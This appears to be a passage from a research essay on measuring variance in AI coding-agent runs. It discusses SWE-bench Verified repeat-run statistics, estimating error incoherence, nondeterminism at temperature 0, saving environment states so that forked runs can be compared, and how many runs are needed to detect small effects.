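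Three runs are too few to tell whether Doubao's failure is deterministic, as *SaaS-Bench* suggests. A model that scores 0.10 in 70% of its runs will do so three times in a row about a third of the time. Runs with equal scores can also fail in different ways. Recording which parts of the task each run completed would let researchers calculate bias and variance for each part, as Hägele and colleagues do for unit tests.

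Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run with the more elaborate of two sets of tools. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Five attempts would therefore include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks.

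We can also roughly estimate error incoherence from these results. The agent's overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If the tasks are independent, the average variance per task is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total error is 1 − 0.344 = 0.656, so incoherence is 0.11 / 0.656, or about 0.17. This estimate counts each task as either solved or unsolved, and ten runs don't measure a standard deviation precisely. Still, it suggests that most of this agent's error comes from tasks it fails nearly every time.

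At temperature 0, the standard deviation was also 1.5 points, apparently because of rounding and differences in what the tools returned. An experiment on agents therefore can't rely on temperature 0 to eliminate variation. It needs deterministic software and an environment that returns the same result for the same action.

The environment also complicates the split by activation. Suppose an agent deletes a file it needs and gets an error message ten steps later. The activations at that message will predict failure very well, but only because they reflect the state of the computer, so steering them won't bring the file back. To find the cause, a researcher would have to intervene before the deletion and let the agent continue from there.

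Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. As with ordinary responses, that first difference may not matter. To find the difference that does, researchers must save a copy of the entire environment at each point where they cut the run, so that every continuation starts from the same state. They can do this for code in a sandbox, but usually not once an agent has sent an email or paid a bill.

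Agent experiments also need many runs to detect small effects. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain in success takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. If an intervention changes only a few forks in a long task, its effect might therefore be easier to detect by continuing from states saved just before those forks than by repeating the whole task.
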